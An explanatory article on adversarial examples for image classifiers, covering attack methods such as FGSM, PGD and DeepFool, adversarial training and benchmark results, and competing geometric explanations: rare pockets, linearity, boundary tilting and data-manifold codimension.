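# Adversarial examples and the geometry of decision boundaries

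## What are adversarial examples and decision boundaries?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In the best-known cases, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts that no viewer would notice, and the network then gives the photograph a wrong label, such as "ostrich". Researchers have known about this weakness in deep networks since 2013 and have reduced it but not eliminated it, even for very small images.

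Much of the work on what causes adversarial examples is geometric. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions with different labels meet. If a tiny change to an image can change its label, the image must lie very close to this boundary. Some researchers attribute the weakness to the boundary's tilt, curvature or complexity. Others think that any classifier in a space with so many dimensions would be vulnerable, or that the cause is what networks learn from their training data.

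### Scores, boundaries and distances

A neural network that classifies images receives each image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. Each image is therefore a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, with coordinates usually scaled from 0 to 1. The network is a function that takes such a point $x$ and returns a score for every class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_{10}(x)$. It labels the image with the class that has the highest score.

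The decision boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of inputs where $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$ and no other class scores higher. Nobody can write down this boundary for a network in practical use. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the geometric work, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) write that current mathematical tools cannot describe the decision regions exactly. Researchers therefore explore the boundary locally, starting from individual images and estimating how far away it is.

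That distance is the length of the smallest change $r$ that gives the image a different label:

$$d(x) = \min_r \|r\| \quad \text{such that } x + r \text{ and } x \text{ receive different labels.}$$

The distance to the decision boundary, averaged over many images, is one measure of a classifier's robustness. It depends only on the classifier, not on the attacker's method.

The length of a change to an image can be measured in several ways. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. If each pixel in a four-pixel image changes by 0.03, two up and two down, the $\ell_2$ length of the change is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.03^2} = 0.06$ and its $\ell_\infty$ length is 0.03. Changing only one pixel, by 0.06, gives the same $\ell_2$ length but doubles the $\ell_\infty$ length.

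For images with thousands of pixels, the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ lengths of the same change can differ greatly. Tests on CIFAR-10 usually limit the $\ell_\infty$ length to 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets each value change by about 3% of its range. Changing every value by this maximum gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74. A distance to the decision boundary is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used.

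### The discovery in 2013

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples", but researchers were already studying how to evade classifiers deliberately. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces this work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues altered spam e-mails to get them past linear filters. Battista Biggio and colleagues were among those who developed it before deep networks became the main target. The new finding in 2013 was that very small changes could fool classifiers, including some of the best image classifiers of the day.

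Szegedy and colleagues treated the search as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ that they had picked beforehand, they looked for the change $r$ of least $\ell_2$ length such that the network labels $x + r$ as $l$ and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so they minimised a sum instead:

$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x + r,\, l).$$

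The loss is low when the network gives label $l$ a high probability, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of the penalty on the size of the change. The method uses L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and searches over values of $c$ to keep the change small while still obtaining the wrong label.

The team attacked very different networks. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used small fully connected classifiers and one built on an autoencoder. For the photographs of ImageNet, they used AlexNet, a convolutional network. They also attacked a car detector built on a network of about a billion parameters, which had learned without labels from about ten million YouTube images. The search succeeded for every image they tried. On 64 images for AlexNet, the average distortion (the root-mean-square change per pixel value) was 0.0065, less than two steps on the 255-step scale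 of an ordinary image file.

On MNIST digits, adversarial changes caused far more errors than larger amounts of random noise. Two of the MNIST networks had test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%, but adversarial changes averaging 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel, or about 1.6 and 1.8 in $\ell_2$ length over 784 pixels, reduced their accuracy on the training images to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the size of the adversarial changes, caused errors on only 4 to 5% of images. So the boundary is close to the images in a few directions and much farther away in most. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" of the input space, but others soon disputed this.

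The team also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that images altered to fool one network often fool another. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second, and ran each network on test images altered to fool the others. The smallest changes that fooled the first network produced an error rate of 26.2% in the other network trained on the same half, but 5.9% in the network trained on the other half, where noise of similar size produced 2.4%. When the team enlarged the same changes to 0.1 per pixel, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still produced error rates below 3%.

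This has a natural geometric interpretation. A minimal adversarial example lies just past the boundary of the attacked network, so a second network whose boundary is slightly farther out will still label it correctly. If a longer step in the same direction makes both networks misclassify the image, their boundaries probably lie in similar directions from it. The evidence in 2013 was limited, though, because all the transfer tests used small non-convolutional networks on digits.

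### How attacks find the boundary

The L-BFGS search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$r = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Here $L(x, y)$ is the training loss for the correct label $y$, and its gradient measures how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. The method moves every pixel up or down by the same amount $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, no other change within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ could raise it more. On MNIST, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 would be large for photographs, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and people can still read them after the change.

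Real losses bend, so a gradient taken at the original image can mislead after a long step. Projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues made the standard attack in 2017, takes many short steps. In the notation of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, step $t$ is

$$\delta^t = \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)\big),$$

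where $\delta$ is the change so far and $\alpha$ the step size. The attack starts from a random change within the limit and recomputes the gradient at every new position. The projection, "proj", trims back any pixel that has moved more than the limit allows.

Both of these attacks limit the size of the change and look for the most damaging change within that limit. DeepFool, from Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, instead looks for the shortest distance to the boundary, treating the boundary as flat at each step. The lead of the current label $i$ over a rival $j$ is $g(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x)$. If $g$ were linear, the boundary would be a flat plane at $\ell_2$ distance $|g(x)| / \|\nabla g(x)\|_2$, and the shortest path to it would run directly against the gradient. With a lead of 0.12 and a gradient of (1, −1, 1, −1), whose length is 2, the plane is 0.06 away and the step moves each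 of the four pixels by 0.03. DeepFool calculates this distance for every rival class, steps towards the nearest plane, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. The number of steps it needs depends on how flat the real boundary is.

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the smallest change, so a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. If a change of length 0.5 moves the input into another region, the boundary is at most 0.5 away and may be much nearer. A failed attack gives no bound, because the boundary may be far away or the search may have gone wrong, as happens under gradient masking, when a network's gradients become useless to attacks.

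A lower bound on the distance to the boundary requires a proof that no smaller change can alter the label. Szegedy and colleagues sketched a way to get one by limiting how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The product of these stretch factors limits how fast the scores can change, so small factors would rule out adversarial examples within a known distance. The factors they computed for AlexNet's eight main layers multiply to roughly 800,000, which makes the guaranteed distance far too small to be useful. Later verification methods do better but, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out, they require a great deal of computation and are mostly limited to particular types of classifier. Most of what researchers know about boundary distance in large networks therefore comes from attacks.

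### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The most successful defence so far is to train on the attacks. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause near each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} L(x + r,\, y;\, \theta) \Big].$$

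In practice, the trainer runs an attack on each batch of images, updates the weights using the altered images and their original labels, and then runs a new attack on the updated network. This is meant to push the decision boundary out of the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each training image.

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training, but their search for these examples was too slow to be practical at scale. Goodfellow and colleagues generated them with the fast gradient sign method and cut a network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though only against the one-step attack used in training. Madry and colleagues replaced that attack with projected gradient descent. Current recipes for CIFAR-10 typically take ten steps per image, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each training iteration then needs about nine times as much compute.

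Synthetic training images have contributed much to recent gains in robust accuracy. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that a network of fixed design rose from 63.96% to 67.31% robust accuracy when it was trained for longer and on twenty million synthetic images instead of one million.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attack can change each image by up to a fixed amount. Ideally, it would count only the images that the network classifies correctly under every change within that limit. As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, the measured value is an upper bound on the true one, because nobody can test every such change and a stronger attack may fool images that survived.

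The usual test of robustness is AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts: two versions of projected gradient descent, FAB, which searches for minimal changes, and the Square attack, which tries out changes without using gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under each of the four attacks.

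RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on this test, shows the defence's progress on CIFAR-10 at the limit of 8/255. An undefended network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images has a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Madry and colleagues' network reaches 44.04%. The top entry, a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues that trained with 300 million synthetic images, reaches 73.71%. The runner-up adds an operation called MeanSparse to that same network. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but attacks adapted to the added operation lowered this to 73.10%, which shows why these figures are upper bounds. The highest figure without such a correction is 74.97% under AutoAttack, which *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported for a large vision transformer. The leaderboard does not list this result.

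So even the best networks still misclassify about a quarter of these tiny images under attack. Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 defended CIFAR-10 networks with undefended ones of the same or similar design and found that the defended networks were, on average, 7.6 percentage points less accurate on these images.

A perfect score may not be the right target, however. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however large the networks and datasets became. They then showed people the images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated from this small trial that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. About one in ten of the altered images no longer matched its label. At 32 × 32 pixels, a change of 8/255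 is sometimes enough that a person would no longer recognize a horse, so a network that changes its answer on such an image has arguably made no mistake.

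## Are adversarial examples rare pockets, or does linearity make them common?

A network can label 98% of unseen digits correctly and still mislabel a near-copy of every one of them. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so dense in the input space that nearly every image has one close to it. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A real number picked at random is practically certain to be irrational, but there are rational numbers as close to it as one likes.

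Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison between adversarial examples and rational numbers into an explicit classifier. It sorts numbers into positive and negative, labelling every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. It makes no mistakes on numbers drawn at random, even though each of those numbers has adversarial examples arbitrarily close to it.

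A neural network cannot behave exactly like this, because its scores change continuously with the input. If one class has a clear lead at some input, it keeps that lead throughout a small ball around the input, whether the input is a correctly classified image or an adversarial example. So the hypothesis must be that near each image there are tiny pockets of wrong labels surrounded by correctly labelled inputs. Szegedy and colleagues thought that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks might create such pockets, but said they did not know how common adversarial examples were.

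If adversarial examples lie in rare pockets, a small random change to one should usually restore the correct label. Networks trained separately should have their pockets in different places, and a classifier with flat boundaries should have none. The 2013 results were already hard to reconcile with the last two predictions. Adversarial examples transferred between networks, and the team had also fooled three linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. Fooling one of these took no larger a change than fooling the networks with hidden layers.

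### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues took the opposite view in 2014: networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts from a linear score, $w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight on pixel value $i$. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$. A change $r$ shifts the score by $\sum_i w_i r_i$, and each term in this sum is largest when $r_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The largest possible shift is therefore

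$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w \cdot r = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, d,$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ the average size of a weight. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each pixel value separately, so a viewer sees no larger change in any one of them when the image has more pixels. The shift in the score, however, grows in proportion to $d$.

If each weight has size 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, which is less than three steps on the 255-step scale, the score can shift by 0.1 for an input with 100 pixel values. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 pixel values, so the same weights and $\varepsilon$ allow a shift of about 150.

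If each pixel value instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the contributions to the score cancel, and the typical shift is only $\varepsilon\, m \sqrt{d}$, or 0.01 for the small image and 0.39 for the large one. The attacker's change moves the score 10 times as far as this noise in the small image and 388 times as far in the large one. A flat boundary can therefore be close in one direction yet very hard to reach by chance. Szegedy and colleagues had seen an extreme case on MNIST, where a classifier still got 51% of the digits right under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them.

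Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close to it because their designers favor nearly linear functions, which are easier to train. The rectified linear unit, a standard building block, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. A network of such units is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into many cells, and within each cell every score is exactly a linear function of the input. Engineers also tune older networks with S-shaped units so that the units stay mostly in the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight.

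### Evidence from attacks and transfer

The success of the fast gradient sign method was evidence for the linear explanation, because a single straight step could easily fail if the score were strongly curved. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, the method raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of distinguishing 3s and 7s. It also worked on the MNIST network mentioned earlier, whose hidden layers use maxout units that each output the largest of several linear functions. A convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 mislabelled 87.15% of altered images.

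Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an image of a 4 forwards and backwards along the attack direction and plotted the scores of all ten classes. The plots were straight lines with a few kinks, and wrong classes scored highest over wide stretches of the path. If the path had been passing through small pockets, a wrong class would have scored highest only briefly. But they plotted this for one digit and one network, and a single path gives little information about the other directions in a space of 784 dimensions.

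Another experiment tested whether adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, in which case averaging many networks should remove them. The team averaged twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble still misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples designed against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of those designed against a single member.

Linearity could also explain transfer. If a score is linear, any change that is long enough and has a large enough component in the harmful direction will cause an error, so two models with similar weights will share many adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. To check this, they took adversarial examples made for a deep maxout network and tested two shallow models on them. One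 was a linear classifier, and the other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near certain stored points. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%, which is still well above chance, and the team granted that their account did not cover every shared mistake.

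Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found a more direct sign that models share a harmful direction. They took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST, a direction that depends only on the data, and moved each digit a distance of 4 along it towards the other class. This reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier from 98.2% to 39%, a quadratic one from 99.3% to 51%, and a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%. The accuracy of a convolutional network fell only from 99.9% to 76%.

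Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues added a pattern to two central pixels of each image of a 3 or a 7, so that the two values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear classifier cannot use this pattern, because neither pixel alone predicts the label, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two values and use the sign of the product to tell the digits apart. Without the pattern, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two classifiers. With it, small perturbations still fooled each classifier, but a perturbation that fooled one did not fool the other. Transfer therefore depends on the models having learned similar things from the data, and near-linearity alone does not guarantee it.

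### Do adversarial examples survive random noise?

If adversarial examples lie in rare pockets, random noise should move them out. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested this on three classifiers: a linear classifier and a convolutional network for MNIST, and OverFeat, a large convolutional network for ImageNet. For each classifier they made 125 adversarial images, using an optimiser that kept the changes as small as possible. They then added Gaussian noise to each adversarial image and to its original, 100 times at each noise level, and recorded the classifier's labels. The noise variance ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the adversarial change.

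Noise had to be considerably stronger than the change that created the adversarial images to push all of them out of the wrong regions, especially for OverFeat. The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones. Stability varied widely around the averages. For OverFeat, in almost every case, either nearly all the noisy copies kept the label or nearly all lost it.

The high dimension of the input limits what this result shows about the shape of the regions. OverFeat takes 146,523 pixel values, so random noise as long as the adversarial change typically moves an image only about 1/380 of that length along any one direction, including the direction back to the boundary. If the boundary is broad and nearly flat, an image that has overshot it by even 1% of the adversarial change will almost always stay on the wrong side. The original image, which is a full adversarial change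 away from the boundary, is even less likely to cross it. But noise would almost always push an image out of a pocket smaller than the noise. The result therefore counts against small pockets, but an adversarial image can pass this test and still lie very close to the boundary.

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, searched more widely around each image. They moved outwards from it in small steps along random, mutually perpendicular directions and recorded where the label first changed and what it changed to. On MNIST they used 784 directions, as many as the input has dimensions, and searched both ways along each. On CIFAR-10 they used 1,000 of the possible 3,072.

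When an attack stopped as soon as the label changed, a small step in nearly every direction from the resulting adversarial example restored the original label. If the boundary were flat, at most half of all directions from a point just past it would lead back across. The region of wrong labels must therefore narrow towards the image, at least on the scale of these steps, and in that respect it looks a little like a pocket.

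The adversarial region also widens quickly. Warren He and colleagues modified the attack to produce examples that stay misclassified after small shifts in many random directions. The average change needed roughly doubled on MNIST, from 0.073 to 0.158 per pixel, and rose by a little over a third on CIFAR-10. They then tested a defence that relabels each image by a majority vote over 100 noisy copies. It gave the correct label to 95% of the minimal adversarial examples on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10, but to only 1% and 5% of those from the modified attack. On both datasets the voting noise was more than twice as large as the minimal adversarial change, which fits with Tabacof and Valle's finding that it takes strong noise to move an image out of the adversarial region.

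### How many directions lead across the boundary?

If adversarial examples fill broad regions, many different directions should lead to them. Tramèr and colleagues tried to count the orthogonal (mutually perpendicular) changes of limited length that fool a network. Their method looks for orthogonal steps that each raise the loss by at least a fraction $\alpha$ of what a step of the same length along the gradient would achieve. The squared cosines of the angles between the gradient and a set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. Each must be at least $\alpha^2$, so there can be at most $1/\alpha^2$ such directions, and one can always construct that many if the space has enough dimensions. If the boundary is flat and the length limit is four times the distance to it, each step needs only a quarter of the full effect, so 16 orthogonal directions will cross it.

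On MNIST, with perturbations limited to an $\ell_2$ length of 5, the team found an average of 44 such directions for a fully connected network, and about 25 of them also fooled a second network. Random combinations of these directions, also of length 5, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, the team found an average of only 15 directions, of which 2 transferred. A length of 5 is about three times the length of the smallest changes that Szegedy and colleagues needed on MNIST, so these inputs lie well beyond the boundary.

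When Tramèr and colleagues searched only the cell around each image where the network is exactly linear, they found an average of only 2.58 orthogonal directions, and few of these changes transferred. The much larger count must therefore come from changes that cross into other cells, where the network is no longer the same linear function but the gradient at the original image is still a good guide. The linear account needs the network to be approximately linear over these longer distances, which exact linearity within a cell does not guarantee.

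Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, and the surveys by Tramèr and by He enforced this by clipping, which means resetting any value outside the range to the nearest limit. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) objected that clipping changes the direction of a step. For example, suppose an image has two black pixels, both at 0, and consider the orthogonal changes (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1). The second would push one pixel below 0, so clipping turns it into (0.1, 0), and the angle between the two changes drops from 90 to 45 degrees. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the constructions on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly orthogonal.

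The objection is serious for the count of 44 because the limit of $1/\alpha^2$ holds only for orthogonal directions. If the angles between them can be smaller, many more directions can lie close to the gradient. The count also looks high because 44 orthogonal steps of length 5 could cross a flat boundary only if it were within about 0.75. Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 along the attack direction in a similar network, which would allow only nine. Averages over different images do not convert exactly, and real boundaries bend, so this comparison gives a reason to doubt the 44 but does not provide a corrected count.

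Clipping is less of a problem for the claim that the regions are broad, because the clipped images were still valid and the networks still mislabelled nearly all the random combinations. It probably affects He and colleagues' results most on MNIST, where most pixels are at or near a limit. Clipping makes the sampled directions lopsided there, which could explain part of the apparent narrowing. Photographs have fewer such pixels, and on CIFAR-10 the vote still restored 71% of the minimal adversarial examples. Tabacof and Valle also clipped their noisy images, but their test does not rely on orthogonality, and they found that clipping barely changed the statistics of the noise.

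Paiton and colleagues searched with both the pixel limits and orthogonality enforced, and found 50 orthogonal directions to a nearby boundary for every CIFAR-10 image they tested, but fewer than 30 for most MNIST digits. This is strong evidence against isolated pockets. The hypothesis holds only in a weaker form, that adversarial examples fill a small share of the space close to an image, which is why adding noise so rarely produces one.

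*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) also supports a link between the harmful directions and the network's local linear form. It describes how to calculate a small set of directions from the linear function that a network computes around an image. Removing the part of each adversarial change that lay along these directions cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%. The effect weakened for changes large enough to move the image out of the region where that linear function applies.

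### Why linearity is not enough

Linearity explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large shift in the score. Whether that shift changes the label depends on the size of the lead it has to overcome. For a linear lead $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $b$ is a constant, the $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary is

$$\frac{|g(x)|}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

In the argument from dimension, the denominator grows with the number of pixels, but Tanay and Griffin objected that the lead in the numerator may grow too. Suppose again that the weights have size 0.1, and that each pixel value adds 0.002 to the lead on average. With 100 pixel values the lead is 0.2, and with 150,528 it is about 301. In both cases the attacker has to change every pixel value by 0.02, so the extra dimensions don't bring the boundary any closer. If the lead stayed at 0.2 in the larger image, a change of about 0.000013 would be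 enough. The argument therefore works only if the lead grows more slowly than the number of pixels, and linearity gives no reason to expect that.

In practice, larger inputs do seem to be easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, found this consistently across image datasets and network designs. They could not tell whether the cause is the design of the networks or high-dimensional geometry combined with the data.

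More linear models are not reliably more vulnerable, either. Tabacof and Valle's linear classifier seemed no easier to fool than their convolutional network on the same digits, so they doubted that linearity was the full explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues could cite the RBF network, a strongly nonlinear model that resists attack in one sense. It mislabelled 55.4% of adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%. However, when they tried to build deeper models on similar principles, all those nonlinear enough to resist attack fitted their training data poorly.

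The three linear classifiers from 2013 show most clearly that linearity alone does not determine how far inputs lie from the decision boundary. They were trained on the same digits and differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. With the weakest penalty, an average change of 0.062 per pixel was enough to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. A stronger penalty raised the required change to 0.1, and the strongest raised it to 0.14, although test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%. All three boundaries were flat, so the difference came from where training had put them.

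## Does the boundary lie close because it is tilted towards the data?

A flat boundary can separate two classes perfectly and still pass very close to every member of both. Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that adversarial examples arise this way. In their account, which they call boundary tilting, the boundary passes between the classes in the right place but tilts so far that it runs nearly parallel to the data on both sides.

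They argued in part that linearity alone does not produce adversarial examples. They built a task with images of 100 × 100 pixels, whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights close to zero for the left half and nearly equal weights for the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

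They also enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on 3s and 7s at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and fooling either one on 99% of the digits required a change of about 0.16 per pixel. But enlarging an image adds pixels without adding detail, so photographs that are larger to begin with may behave differently.

### A worked example in two dimensions

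Suppose that each input has two coordinates. One class is centred at +1 on the first axis and the other at −1, and a linear classifier with the weight vector $w = (\cos t, \sin t)$ labels each input by the sign of $w \cdot x$. Because $w$ has length 1, the distance from the class centre $(1, 0)$ to the boundary is simply

$$|w \cdot x| = \cos t.$$

When $t$ is 0, the boundary is a vertical line midway between the classes, at a distance of 1 from each centre. The distance falls to 0.017 when $t$ is 89 degrees.

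A strongly tilted boundary can still be perfectly accurate. It labels an input at $(1, s)$ correctly when $\cos t + s \sin t$ is positive, that is, when $s > -\cot t$. By symmetry, it labels an input at $(-1, s)$ correctly when $s < \cot t$. At 89 degrees, $\cot t$ is also about 0.017, so the classifier makes no mistakes if every input stays within, say, 0.01 of the first axis. On any test set drawn from such data, this boundary and the vertical one would both classify every input correctly, although this one is 57 times closer to the class centres.

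The shortest path from $(1, 0)$ to the steep boundary is the step $(-0.0003, -0.0174)$. It leaves the first coordinate, which separates the classes, almost unchanged and moves the input in a direction where the data hardly vary. The boundary is flat, so its closeness is not due to curvature or pockets. In two dimensions, random noise of similar size would often push the input across the boundary too, but it rarely would in an image with thousands of pixel values, so the tilt can go unnoticed until someone attacks the classifier.

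### Tilt as an angle

Tanay and Griffin measure tilt by comparison with the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives each image the label of the class whose average image is closer. They take the average image $i$ of one class and reflect it in the boundary, as if in a mirror. For the nearest-centroid classifier, the reflection $m$ lands exactly on the other class's average, $j$. If a boundary passes very close to $i$, the reflection stays close to $i$ as well. They define the strength of the adversarial examples as

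$$s = \arctan\left(\frac{\|j - m\|}{\|i - m\|}\right),$$

which runs from zero up to a right angle. In the worked example the two lengths are $2 \sin t$ and $2 \cos t$, so the strength is $t$ itself. More generally, if the boundary passes through the midpoint between the two averages, the strength equals the angle between the classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier.

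Tilting the boundary along a direction of low variance reduces accuracy only slightly. Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect for normally distributed data with a variance of 1 along one axis and one millionth along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of inputs, yet brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input. If the variance along the second axis is zero, no labels change. So whenever the data have directions of very low variance, an accurate linear classifier can be tilted to become much easier to fool while staying about as accurate.

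### Does overfitting cause the tilt?

Tanay and Griffin propose that training produces such a tilted boundary when it overfits. Suppose the training data in the two-dimensional example include an unusual member of the +1 class at (−0.1, 0.01) and an unusual member of the −1 class at (0.1, −0.01). No vertical line puts both on the correct side. A straight boundary can do so only if it tilts by more than 84 degrees, which leaves the two class centres less than 0.1 away from it on average.

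The same thing happened in the task with black and white half-images when Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. They used a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that maximises the gap between the classes. With regularisation, which here allows some training errors in exchange for a wider gap, the boundary tilted by only 3 degrees. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every noise image and the boundary tilted by 87 degrees. Barely visible changes that looked like noise were then enough to make the SVM misclassify images.

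On 3s and 7s from MNIST, the tilt rose from 4 degrees under the strongest regularisation to 83 degrees under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. As regularisation weakened beyond that point, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the boundary tilted increasingly along directions of low variance. It never tilted along directions in which the digits do not vary at all, because doing so would not have improved the fit to the training images.

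Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks overfit in a similar, nonlinear way, but they did not test this. One of their results also complicates the link between tilting and overfitting, because it shows that a strongly tilted classifier can generalise well. When they rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, the SVM's test error fell slightly, to 1.2%, but its boundary, measured in the original pixel space, tilted by about 86 degrees. Rescaling magnifies pixels that hardly vary, so a modest weight on one of these pixels after rescaling becomes a very large weight on the original pixel.

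### The data manifold and codimension

Image data varies little in many directions. Many researchers assume that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a thin set with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated that 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variance. A curved manifold can have fewer dimensions than the flat space that contains it. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the manifold of natural images has about 20 dimensions, while the inputs that an undefended network confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060.

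Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argued that the important quantity is the codimension, $d - k$, where the input space has $d$ dimensions and the data manifold has $k$. To withstand every change of length up to $\varepsilon$, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around the manifold, and this tube has $d$ dimensions even if the manifold has only two.

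They proved that training images cover very little of this tube. Suppose that a classifier is correct within an $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of each of $n$ training points, as ideal adversarial training would guarantee. If the manifold has a finite $k$-dimensional volume $V$, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough that the tube does not run into itself, the share of the tube that these balls cover is at most

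$$\frac{b_d}{b_{d-k}} \cdot \frac{n\,\varepsilon^k}{V},$$

where $b_j$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $j$ dimensions. For a two-dimensional manifold the first fraction equals $2\pi/d$. One of their test cases has two parallel squares, 20 units on a side and 2 units apart, with 450 training points in all. Every point on the squares is within 1 unit of a training point. But with $\varepsilon = 1$ the balls cover at most 3.5% of the tube in 100 dimensions and 0.7% in 500.

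This theorem limits what training near the data can guarantee, but it does not prove that a network will misclassify points in the rest of the tube. In the paper's experiments, networks did misclassify points there. After adversarial training on the squares with $\varepsilon = 1$, changes smaller than $\varepsilon$ still fooled the networks, and the changes needed became smaller as the codimension grew. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point remained correct on the same data. High codimension therefore allows adversarial examples, but not every classifier has to have them.

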